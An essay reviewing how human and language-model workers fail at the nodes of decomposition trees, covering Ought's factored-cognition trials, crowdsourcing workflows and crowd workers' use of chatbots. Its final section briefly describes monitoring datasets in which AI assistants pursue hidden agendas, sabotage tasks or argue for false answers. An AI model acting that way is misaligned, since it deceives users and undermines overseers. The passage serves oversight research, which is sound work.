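# How language-model and human workers fail differently at the nodes of decomposition trees

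## Decomposition trees and the workers at their nodes

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question too large for one worker. Someone splits the question into subquestions, splits those again where they are still too large, and gives each piece to a separate worker. The answers then pass back up until the worker at the top can answer the original question. The original question is called the root, and the tree's final answer to it is the root answer. Each piece of work in the tree is a node, which consists of one question, a limited amount of material to work from, and one answer. The worker at a node may be a person or a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text in response to written instructions. Researchers began with people, but most now use models, and the two kinds of worker fail in different ways.

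In an invented example, the root question is "Did the new booking rule shorten waits at Hospital A?" The worker at the root asks how long patients waited before the rule, how long they waited after it, and what else changed at the hospital in the meantime. Three other workers each take one of these subquestions. The first has last year's appointment records and reports an average wait of 40 days. The second has this year's records and reports 31 days. The third goes through the hospital's announcements and finds that a second clinic opened in the month the rule took effect. None of them needs to know why the subquestions are being asked. The root worker, who has never opened the records, has to answer the root question from these three reports.

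### What a node receives and returns

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a full specification of a node (Ought is a non-profit that ran many of the early experiments with people). The worker has 15 minutes and a workspace with three parts: the question, a body listing the subquestions asked so far and their answers, and the reply. Sending the reply ends the job. The answer to one of a node's subquestions is called a child answer, and turning the child answers into a single reply is called recomposition. In the hospital tree, recomposition happens only at the root, but in a deeper tree it happens at every node with children.

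Ought writes H for a human worker with 15 minutes and f(x, n) for any procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to such workers. In the simplest procedure, f(x, n) = H(x), the worker answers unaided. A tree corresponds to f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n), where the worker may pass parts of the task to other workers, who may do the same, as long as the total number of calls stays within n. Whoever asks a subquestion decides how many of the remaining calls it may use, and any unused calls are returned with the answer. Letting n grow without bound gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealisation proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

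When material is too long to fit in a question, Ought uses a pointer, which is a label that stands for something like a book or a long list. A worker can open the pointer to look at part of the material, or pass it on unopened. For example, the root worker at Hospital A could pass on a pointer to "the appointment records" without reading them.

The context limit is the rule on how much of the rest of the problem a worker may see. Depending on the design, it may hide the root question from the children, as in the hospital tree, cap how much text a worker can read, or forbid contact between workers except through questions and answers.

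### Where the idea comes from

In crowdsourcing, people post small paid tasks online for strangers to do. These workers have little time and unknown expertise, so anyone who gives them a difficult task has to divide it into smaller ones. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and later workflows that use language models. One standard case is Soylent, a system for shortening text. Some workers marked passages that could be shorter, others rewrote any passage that at least two people had marked, and a final group voted out rewrites that broke the grammar or changed the meaning. These steps are more a sequence than a tree, but the same literature also includes trees. In Turkomatic, for example, the crowd workers kept dividing a task until the pieces were simple enough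 to do.

A more ambitious version came from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it with a thought experiment. You could answer many more questions in 15 minutes with a computer if, during that time, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own, and get their answers immediately. Each copy could then have 100 assistants too, and so on down the tree. Ought calls reasoning through many small, mostly independent tasks "factored cognition". In Christiano's scheme, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, developers train a machine to imitate what the people in the tree do, then apply what it has learned repeatedly to do more than the people could.

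Ought hoped that people who each see only a little could jointly supervise an AI that knows more than any of them. Crowdsourcing limits each worker's context because workers will not stay long, whereas Ought limited it to test whether a group could judge what none of its members could judge alone. Workers who could read everything would not have tested that. Small explicit steps also leave a record that others can check and a machine can learn from. But the whole computation may go wrong even when every worker acts sensibly on what she sees. Ought acknowledged this and proposed letting workers call up the entire tree for inspection, though it added that reasoning about a large computation in small pieces would itself be hard.

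Limiting the information a worker receives is less effective when the worker is a language model. A person who is not given a real hospital's records usually does not have them. A model, however, may have been trained on a published report about the same hospital, and a short context does not remove anything it learned from that report.

### Why models took over

In 2019 Ought had to use people as workers because machine learning systems were, as it wrote in *What we do and why* (2019), "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning". It planned to rely on people until machines could do the work. In Ought's own trial, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered about 30% of a set of multi-step web questions. In 2022 Ought released a software library for writing decompositions, and *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* lists the three ways of running them: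 with people, with a model, or with both.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, had already used GPT-3 for every job in a small arithmetic tree: listing the function values a problem required, computing them, and combining them. The tree solved the shallowest problems 22.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when GPT-3 answered directly. Three levels down, the figures were 0.9% and zero, because one wrong step is enough to spoil the result. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) took the idea of linking model calls from crowdsourcing. In its study of 20 people, linked steps gave better results than a single prompt about 82% of the time.

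One attraction of using language models as workers was their lower cost. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that models label text better and more cheaply than crowdworkers, and sometimes than experts. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several more studies in which models match or surpass crowdworkers on language tasks. Most of that evidence, though, concerns single, self-contained tasks rather than the linked tasks of a decomposition tree.

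The difference in speed is larger and harder to dispute. One of Ought's trees ran for more than two months without reaching a root answer. Shortening a text with Soylent's crowd took between 44 and 489 minutes and occupied 158 to 362 workers. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt the workflow with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, an average run took about 105 seconds and 127 model calls. They timed it on different texts, so the ratio is rough, but differences between newspaper articles could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The model is also available at any hour, whereas one crowd system needed a median of 14 minutes to find a suitable person, and 15 hours when it screened candidates closely.

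Repeating a step exactly is easier with a model than with a person. A researcher cannot return a person to the state she was in before she read the question and have her answer it again. Ought noted that humans "are not functional data structures", and worked around this by giving the next step to someone else and relying on the notes in the workspace. With a model, the researcher can send exactly the same text a thousand times, or change one word and send it again. The answers will still vary, since models normally choose their words partly at random. When Wu and colleagues had students rebuild crowdsourcing pipelines with a model, one student turned Soylent's voting step into a grammar check in the belief that models do not vary as people do. Because model answers do vary, voting would have helped for the same reason it helped with the crowd.

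### Where an error starts and what kind it is

A wrong root answer may begin when the root worker writes the subquestions. "How long did patients wait?" leaves unclear whether the wait starts when a doctor refers the patient or when the patient books. The difference matters because a rule that made people book later would shorten the wait from booking without anyone seeing a doctor sooner. The root worker could also leave out the question about other changes and never learn of the new clinic. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation on each answer, warns that a model dividing a problem itself may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one.

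A sound subquestion can still get a wrong answer. The worker with this year's records might read the wrong column, or stop at June.

Recomposition can fail even when the child answers are correct. If the root worker subtracts 31 from 40 and credits the booking rule with all nine days, it has ignored the new clinic, even though another worker reported it. Wu and colleagues describe a cruder case, in which a model combined contradictory subtask results into an essay and kept both versions, giving a university's mascot as both a Scot and an owl.

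It is not always easy to tell whether a vague question or a careless answer caused an error. For example, the child might report the wait from booking when the root worker wanted it from referral. A workable test is to ask whether a careful worker with the same limited context would have made the same choice. If so, the fault lies in the question.

Errors at any of these places also differ in how they behave on repetition. A random error changes from one attempt to the next, as when a worker copies 31 as 13. A systematic error leans the same way each time: a worker who always leaves out patients who cancelled may report figures that are too low for both years. A shared error is one that several workers, or repeated runs of one model, make on the same subquestion. For a numerical answer the three can be written as a sum:

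answer = truth + b + s + e

Here b is the individual worker's bias, s is the error that all workers share on this subquestion, and e is random error. Averaging repeated answers from the same worker reduces only e. Averaging across workers with different biases also reduces b. Neither reduces s. For example, if the records have a column headed "wait" that counts from booking, ten workers may all use it, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. An error's effect on the root also varies. The worker who omits cancelled appointments in both years gets both averages wrong, but the root needs only the difference between them, which may be nearly right.

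Ten runs of one model have the same b, so the model's own lean is an error that all ten votes share. This is the main reason to doubt that calling a model ten times is like asking ten people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reached that view after rebuilding three crowd workflows. They report that people brought different perspectives without prompting, while the model needed varied instructions and extra checks to produce any variety, though they say they did not test this systematically. Yang and colleagues raise a related objection, that majority voting among model answers works only if the right answer is also the most common one.

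### The usual claims about each worker

Researchers and designers often describe language-model workers as very knowledgeable but literal, overconfident, easily swayed by wording, and without memory from one node to the next. They say human workers reason more deeply but tire, misread, and carry habits from one node to another. Each of these claims is a hypothesis, and some have less support than their popularity suggests.

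An early source for the sensitivity to wording is *AI Chains*, in which Wu and colleagues wrote that crowd workflows guard against mental load and long tasks, while chains of model calls guard against weak reasoning and prompts that work unpredictably. In their survey, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe tiredness as the typical problem with crowds and contrast it with models' tendency to invent facts. Ought found that even its well-trained participants sometimes misread the question or the text, so it turned to voting.

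Several of these differences may come as much from how the task is set up as from the worker. Soylent's crowd workers marked passages with a mouse, so they could not return a phrase that was absent from the text. The students' models had only written instructions and often returned altered sentences, partly because they had no equivalent way to select text. Similarly, a model forgets the previous node because the program that calls it starts a fresh run, but that program could pass the earlier work along. A person who does twenty nodes in an afternoon remembers them whether or not the designer wants that.

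The most outdated claim is that people reason more deeply than language models. In 2022, Wu, Terry and Cai listed multi-step reasoning among the things language models lacked. That is no longer true of models in general, because reasoning models now write out a long chain of working before they answer. How much of this reasoning a model does on one small subquestion, when it can't see most of the problem, is a separate question.

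## What went wrong when people worked the nodes

In the early trials, the workers at the nodes were strangers paid a few cents per task. Many of Ought's later participants came from AI research organisations and discussed strategy in a chat. Comparing the two groups of trials helps separate errors caused by careless workers from errors caused by splitting up the work.

### Strangers paid by the task

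Bernstein, Little and colleagues recruited workers for *Soylent* (2010) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. After dealing with 8,809 of them, the researchers offered a rule of thumb that about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks are poor. They describe two extreme types of worker. The "Lazy Turker" does the least that will earn the payment. One such worker, asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men*, added a single character of text. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. One, asked to reword a phrase, replaced an adjective with a string of ten others and left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also introduced errors, including an edit that called the novel a film.

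Find-Fix-Verify was a remedy for both lazy and eager workers. It has different people mark passages, rewrite them and vote on the rewrites. A lazy worker who can choose what to correct will pick the easiest mistake, but here other people have already chosen the passage she has to fix. An eager worker sees the whole paragraph but can change only the marked words, and no worker votes on her own rewrite.

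This limited the two types' errors but didn't eliminate them. In the shortening trials, 37 of 126 suggested edits were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, along with 15 edits that were fine, so they misjudged about a quarter of the suggestions. In the proofreading trials, the crowd found 33 of 49 mistakes and corrected 29 of those. The other four were each in a passage with another, more noticeable mistake. Workers fixed that one and stopped, so they were still doing the minimum within a smaller task.

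One kind of error came from dividing the work. A technical sentence described two items in parallel, each with a short name in brackets. The worker editing one item cut the name, the worker editing the other cut the description, and the two halves no longer matched. Each cut was reasonable on its own, and neither worker could have known about the other's edit.

Turkomatic gave the crowd more freedom by also letting workers decide how to divide the job. In its best-known failure, workers answered a request for department chairs with chairs from IKEA. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, who presented the system at CSCW 2012, named three ways in which it broke down. In derailment, an early bad division or answer sent later workers in the wrong direction. In cycling, workers kept passing on a task without making it any smaller. In starvation, nobody took up a piece of work, so everything that depended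 on it had to wait.

Adding redundant workers did not fix these problems, and the IKEA case suggests one reason. If a worker sees the word "chairs" without the university it belongs to, extra workers may well make the same mistake. Results improved when five expert workers replaced the open crowd, which suggests that much of the trouble came from the workers rather than the tree. But five people are too few to show whether skill, effort or a better idea of what the requester wanted made the difference.

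### Ought's first trials

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for what went wrong in Ought's 2018 trials of Mosaic, a web app for working on trees of questions. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Six used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In all but the last session, each worker had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per node.

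The clearest result was that questions took at least six times as long when worked as a tree. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours. Since the sessions lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, but it did not test this.

Some of the overhead came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each node. Participants had no settled norm on whether to use all of a node's time budget or return what was left. Ought also found that choosing which node someone should work on next was harder for a human organiser than it had expected, so it wrote software to do it. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited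 time who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles save time, but a root answer that depends on them is weaker evidence that workers with limited context could have found it.

Relay did not use a decomposition tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and then left notes and code for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, worked about 47 hours in total, and solved four of the problems.

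Solving four problems out of 40 is a better result than it sounds. Only 25 of the problems received five or more attempts, so each of the other 15 had at most 40 minutes of work. The players' skill also varied a great deal, and some could not have solved these puzzles even without interruptions. The experiment lacked a no-tree control, in which the same people try the same puzzles alone, so nobody can say how many of the 36 failures came from the handovers.

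The players' behaviour is more informative than the score. Players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and started leaving the problem in better shape for the next person. They couldn't be sure a stranger's code was correct, and sometimes it wasn't. Someone with ten minutes often lacks the time both to check the code she inherits and to add to it. Restating the puzzle more simply, writing tests for parts of the code, and keeping a list of next steps all seemed to help, but they took time away from solving the puzzle itself.

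### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's 2020 experiment was easier to score, because every tree had a known answer and the workers at the nodes only judged steps that someone else had written. An expert read a film review and wrote a root claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The same expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations to undermine it. Judges saw one step without the others, either a subclaim with its quotations or the root claim with its subclaims, and gave a probability that the claim was true. Those who saw the root claim had to assume that its subclaims were true.

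Ought analysed 49 of these trees and 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges on every step. To reach a verdict on a tree, it took a chosen percentile of the judgments on each step and compared the result with a threshold:

accept the root claim if, for every step i, percentile p of the judgments on i > threshold t

One weak step is enough to sink a tree, so Ought calls this a "weakest-link" rule.

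Judges also saw each root claim with no evidence (depth 0) and with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: root claim only | 72 | 59 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1: with quotations | 30 | 69 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
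| 2: with subclaims and quotations | 1 | 23 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 80%. At depth 0, judges had no evidence and were guessing. Their median answer was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The fitted settings still gave them perfect precision, because the procedure accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

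The gap between depths 1 and 2 is also very small. People accepted ten true claims and one false claim at depth 2, compared with nine true and two false at depth 1. Ought said that its results did not show whether the two depths really differ, and I don't see how to conclude anything more from them.

The settings mattered more than the depth. At depth 2, changing from the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 to the median and a threshold of 75 cut precision from 0.90 to 0.60 and recall from 0.38 to 0.25. With seven or eight judges on a typical step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgment, so the best-scoring rule let the most doubtful judge veto a step. This probably worked because the judges tended to believe claims, which is a shared error in the terms of the earlier formula. On most steps their average was above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

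To see why trees failed, Ought fixed the percentile at 25 and the threshold at 50. It then found nine false positives, where the procedure accepted a false claim, and twelve false negatives, where it rejected a true one. Most of these errors had more than one cause. Judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence in eight of the nine false positives, and an individual step was too complex in eight of the nine as well.

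One false root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed the gap, but the expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

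Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, which could be as long as 5,000 characters, but the rebuttal was limited to 200. Ought estimates that in such cases the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review. An ideal judge with the same quotations would probably have misjudged this claim too.

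The judges contributed little to the twelve false negatives. Mistakes by the experts, who had read the whole review, contributed substantially to eight. In six, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree, as when Ebert spends a paragraph making a film sound good without any one sentence saying so. In five, it was unclear whether the root claim was true.

The results from these trees may not generalise far. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to write claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many judges worked on several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgments when people reported that they had learned too much.

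### Whether people tire

None of these trials measured whether workers got worse over time. The largest body of evidence on that question goes against the usual claim that they do. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers produced over three to nine months. It compared accuracy at the start and end of each worker's time on a task, for everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks. Accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

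About 7% of the workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions cut corners by using stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Differences between workers mattered much more than changes in any one worker.

But these workers could stop whenever they liked. Only about a quarter of the people who described images reached 100 tasks, and about one in twenty did in the other two jobs. People who found the work exhausting had presumably left. Hata and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the accuracy workers needed to get paid. The requirement barely changed accuracy, but it did change who stayed. When workers could see their own score and needed 96%, 200 of 267 quit after falling below it. Comparing the first and last weeks could also miss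 a decline within each day if people recovered overnight.

Studies of longer or less voluntary work support the claim more strongly. Hata and colleagues cite a US Air Force finding that airmen's thinking and physical condition deteriorated steadily during long mandatory shifts. In *SingleMALD*, where listeners decided whether recordings were real words, accuracy generally fell as a session went on.

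*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and two of the three showed the trend clearly. The paper treats this as a sign of working on autopilot, but runs can also lengthen without fatigue. Three equally common labels in random order give runs of 1.5 on average, and if one label comes to make up 60% of a batch, the average rises to about 1.8. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same batches, which favours fatigue, though the evidence comes from only three people.

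The evidence from exam marking is weaker still. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports that raters on evening shifts scored test answers slightly less accurately than raters on day shifts. Some evening raters had come from another job and may have been tired. But the likelier explanation, according to the paper, is that evening shifts were shorter and so gave raters less practice.

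People do tire, but there is little sign that fatigue ruins short tasks done at their own pace. Workers in a decomposition tree may not be able to set their own pace. In a live session like Ought's, other participants are waiting for a child answer, so a worker who would have taken a break on Mechanical Turk has a reason to carry on.

### Why people misread

There is better evidence that workers misread than that they got tired, although the rate of misreading depends heavily on who the workers are. Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, ran nearly the same survey on Mechanical Turk four times, always requesting US-based workers with a 95% approval rate. They discarded 2.4% of the responses in 2013, 5.2% in 2018, 12.4% in 2019 and 88.8% in 2022.

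They attributed most of the decline to poor English rather than cheating. The survey asked people to "describe the last time" they had removed something from a social network, and in 2022 almost 10% answered with a time, such as "11:00 PM". Another question asked for the company where two characters, Greg and Homer, worked, which the survey had named four times. At least 17 people seem to have searched the web instead and answered with something from *The Simpsons*. Others apparently took "company" to mean the people one spends time with.

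Marshall and colleagues inferred fluency from the answers and did not test anyone's English, so the exact share is uncertain. The wrong answers varied, which makes a single bot or shared tool a less likely cause. They also found clusters of surveys with the same odd mistakes, which suggests that some people were working together or running several accounts. Asking five such workers the same subquestion may therefore produce fewer than five independent answers.

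Reading checks, the usual safeguard, did not catch all of the bad responses. Of the 222 people whose responses Marshall and colleagues threw out in 2022, 69 had answered both of the survey's checks correctly.

Fluent people also misread, for other reasons. When Bernstein and colleagues let office staff and students write their own requests to the crowd, one request was for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse. Workers read only far enough to learn that they needed a picture, and stopped once they had found one. This was a failure of effort, which a separate subquestion about the licence might have prevented. The IKEA chairs look more like a failure of context, which splitting the task further could make worse. The low figure for 2013 shows that frequent misreading is not inevitable among human workers.

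### What the trials say about decomposition

Some alignment researchers think that trials like these count heavily against decomposition, which they often call problem factorization. They argue that companies and bureaucracies have long had strong reasons to divide intellectual work among people who each see a part of it, yet often do it badly even when everyone means well, because coordinating the parts takes so much effort. On this view, Relay's result was predictable. Players spent their minutes catching up on notes and repeating earlier work, and little progress accumulated. The critics also argue that if people are to rely on decomposition to supervise AI, it has to work for nearly every part of a hard problem, since one part that is hard to divide can spoil the rest.

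Defenders reply that the trials were small and put people under unusually tight constraints. Ten minutes may be barely enough to read a difficult problem and the notes on it, and most Relay players had no agreed method and little practice. Ought itself called the 2018 sessions exploratory and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also tended to pick demanding tests, on which a failure is weaker evidence than a success would have been.

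For Relay this reply seems right, since the trial had no control and many of the problems got little work. It is less convincing for Mosaic, whose participants were capable and discussed strategy during the sessions, yet needed an hour or more for questions that one person could answer in ten minutes. But questions that one person can easily handle gain the least from a tree, so the overhead on SAT questions is weak evidence about questions that are too big for anyone to answer alone.

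Larger trials might have narrowed the disagreement. After the claim trees, Ought hoped to try deeper trees and much longer texts. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, later commented on Evans's (2020) *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results were not "very conclusive". Dai had found no newer report and asked what had happened.

Defenders also argue that human organisations are a poor guide to trees of language models. Colleagues compete for credit, and each new one has to learn how the others work. Copies of one model have less reason to compete, and a designer can work out a good procedure once and give it to all of them. Critics answer that small teams with a common goal also have coordination problems, and that organisations tend to get worse as they grow. More trials with people would not settle this, because the defenders' argument depends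 on how models behave when they do the same work.

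## Comparing model and human workers on the same subtasks

Much of what researchers believe about how people and models perform at the nodes of a decomposition tree comes from comparing a model's results with those of a crowd that worked years earlier, on different texts and under different rules. The answers may differ because of these conditions rather than the workers. A fair comparison gives both workers the same subtask under the same conditions, or as close to that as possible.

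### What to hold fixed

For the subquestion about this year's waits at Hospital A, the person and the model should get the same wording, records and answer format. If the person fills in a box labelled "days" while the model writes free text, the label gives only the person a hint. Unpublished or invented records are better, because the model may have read about a real hospital during training. If the person may search the web or open a spreadsheet, the model should have those tools too.

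Budgets are harder to match because a person's is measured in minutes and a model's in tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), with no standard conversion between them. A researcher could spend the same amount of money on each, or give each a budget so large that increasing it would no longer improve the answers. The choice can change which one performs better, since the price of one person's answer may buy hundreds from a model.

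Whether workers can ask questions also affects the comparison. A person in a live session can ask whether "wait" starts at referral or at booking. A model in an automated run usually has to guess, and so does a Mechanical Turk worker. If only one worker can ask, the test partly measures the value of asking.

The number of workers per node can be enough to reverse a result. If three people are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. The group looks better than a single run of a model that is right 75% of the time, even though the model is more accurate than each person.

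Early studies found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, labelled text more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, but critics said that the studies departed from normal crowdsourcing practice and judged individual workers instead of the whole process. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports a more careful test, in which 415 workers used two interfaces to label 3,177 pieces of sentences from scholarly articles. The researchers combined the 40 labels for each piece using eight methods, but the crowd's best result was still less accurate than GPT-4's.

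A fair comparison also has to say which people took part. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to name their human reference population and to compare patterns of error as well as scores. Error patterns matter for trees because combining two workers with the same score could gain a lot if they fail on different subquestions, but gains nothing if they fail on the same ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the uncertainty in any human score and for every important difference between the tests given to people and to the model. Few comparisons in this field would meet that standard.

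### When the human workers use models

A researcher who pays people for answers may be buying a model's answers without knowing it, because a worker can copy the subquestion into a chatbot and paste back the reply. Suppose a share q of the human answers come about this way. Suppose also that the workers use the same model the researcher is testing, and that they pick the questions to copy at random. If unaided people are right a fraction h of the time and the model a fraction m, then:

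measured gap = m − [(1 − q)h + qm] = (1 − q)(m − h)

Copying makes people and models seem more alike than they are. If a third of the answers are copied, a true gap of 18 percentage points looks like 12.

A third is a realistic estimate of the share of crowd workers who use a language model on some tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one when summarising the abstracts of medical papers. A few weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated the share at 33% to 35% among 161 workers on Prolific, a similar website aimed at academic researchers. Both estimates relied on a classifier, a program that learns to tell human summaries from machine-made ones. The Prolific researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so workers may use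 models less when the subquestion is short.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave an ordinary five-minute survey about drones to American workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged workers who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 4 of 50 workers (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a model, and some of the admissions may have been careless clicks, but such errors could hardly explain a tenfold difference between two sites with the same entry requirements. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

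Asking people not to use a model helps on Prolific, the better site, where Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group of 50 who were asked. In the summarising task, asking directly and also showing the text as an image, which prevents copying, cut estimated model use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly. At least 27.5% of the workers may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

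Detecting model use is no more dependable. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of model use, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. The evidence on speed is mixed. Workers who admitted using a model for the summaries took 21.9% less time than the others, but the people flagged by Xu and Malkin took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be due to chance. Workers' own reports are also unreliable. Of 31 people whose summaries showed strong signs of model use, only 11 admitted it.

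The most damaging effect for a tree may be that workers' answers become less independent. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model resembled one another more than human summaries did. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. If five workers paste a subquestion into the same chatbot, they may all return the same answer, so errors that used to vary between workers become shared.

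Copying does not necessarily make answers worse. The suspected machine-made summaries kept more of the essential keywords (40.1% against 31.2%). The people Xu and Malkin flagged did worse on a simple reading check (67.4% correct against 90.9%), but nearly all of them were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others were on Prolific, so the difference may come from the site. Copying from chatbots is a problem for any new human sample, but not for Ought's trials or the original Soylent experiments, which took place before chatbots were available.

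### Rebuilding crowd workflows with a model

In 2023, Wu and colleagues had students rebuild published crowdsourcing workflows with the language models of the time. The models could do some of the crowd's jobs, but success varied with the skill a step required, how well the student understood what models can do, and how the worker handled the material. The failures with Soylent, such as the missing vote and the altered sentences, came from the set-up and are weak evidence of how well a model can edit.

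Wu and colleagues also concluded that people and models are sensitive to different things in an instruction. This is plausible, since a person can often use common sense to fill a gap where a model needs the missing part spelled out. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that small changes in instructions alter crowdworkers' answers too, so a study would have to give people and models the same set of instructions to show the difference.

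The students' exercise could not show how models and people differ on the same subtasks, because it had no matched group of human workers. The only human results came from the original papers, whose crowd workers had different inputs and interfaces and worked for requesters with years of practice. A poor model result may also reflect one student's prompts. The exercise is a good source of ideas about which steps suit models, but its measurements are weak.

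Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew more general advice from their survey and from three workflows they rebuilt: Soylent; Cascade, which sorts items into a taxonomy; and Mechanical Novel, which writes a short story. They concluded that a designer can keep a crowd workflow's broad strategy but has to change how each step carries it out. Besides the lack of variety in one model's answers, they found that models are weak at checking their own work, and they recommend building checks into the workflow instead of asking the model whether its answer is good. Since model calls are fast and cheap, a designer can include more of these checks than would be practical with a crowd.

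Their best evidence that the rebuilt workflows help is that raters preferred stories written with the workflow to stories the model wrote from a single prompt. This compares two ways of using a model, so it doesn't show whether a crowd would have written better stories. Their survey also ends in August 2023, before reasoning models, which may be better at checking their own work.

### The same questions for people and GPT-5-mini

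Between November 2025 and February 2026, researchers gave people and a model the same questions, using 1,886 items from nine datasets. They recruited the people on Prolific from a pool with experience evaluating AI, and 420 remained after attention checks. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the best models of late 2026.

The items included questions about long stories (QuALITY), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), extremely hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and questions that may take several web searches (FACTS Search). In three other datasets, workers read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and judged whether the behaviour was suspicious. The assistant might be a tutor steering a student towards something unsafe (Hidden Agenda), an agent sabotaging its task (SHADE-Arena) or an assistant arguing for a false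 answer (Web of Lies).

The researchers left out one dataset of short factual questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to tune their methods and tested on the other 952. Three people answered each item. Individually, people were right 43.5% of the time, and their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model.

The model and the people were both right on 41.0% of the items and both wrong on 22.2%. Only the model was right on 27.9%, and only the people on 8.9% (85 items). If they had erred independently within each dataset, the people alone would have been right on about 115 items. So they tended to fail on the same questions, but the overlap was far from complete.

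Some errors fell into recognisable types. In FACTS Search, people found some facts that took one lookup and that the model had missed, such as the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when the answer required a chain of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when the tutor was trying to get someone's email address, and the model noticed dangerous links disguised as study material. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. Across the other datasets, the researchers saw people succeed through familiar or intuitive judgments and the model through calculation, obscure facts and details buried in long texts, but they had only 5 to 14 items per dataset on which people alone were right.

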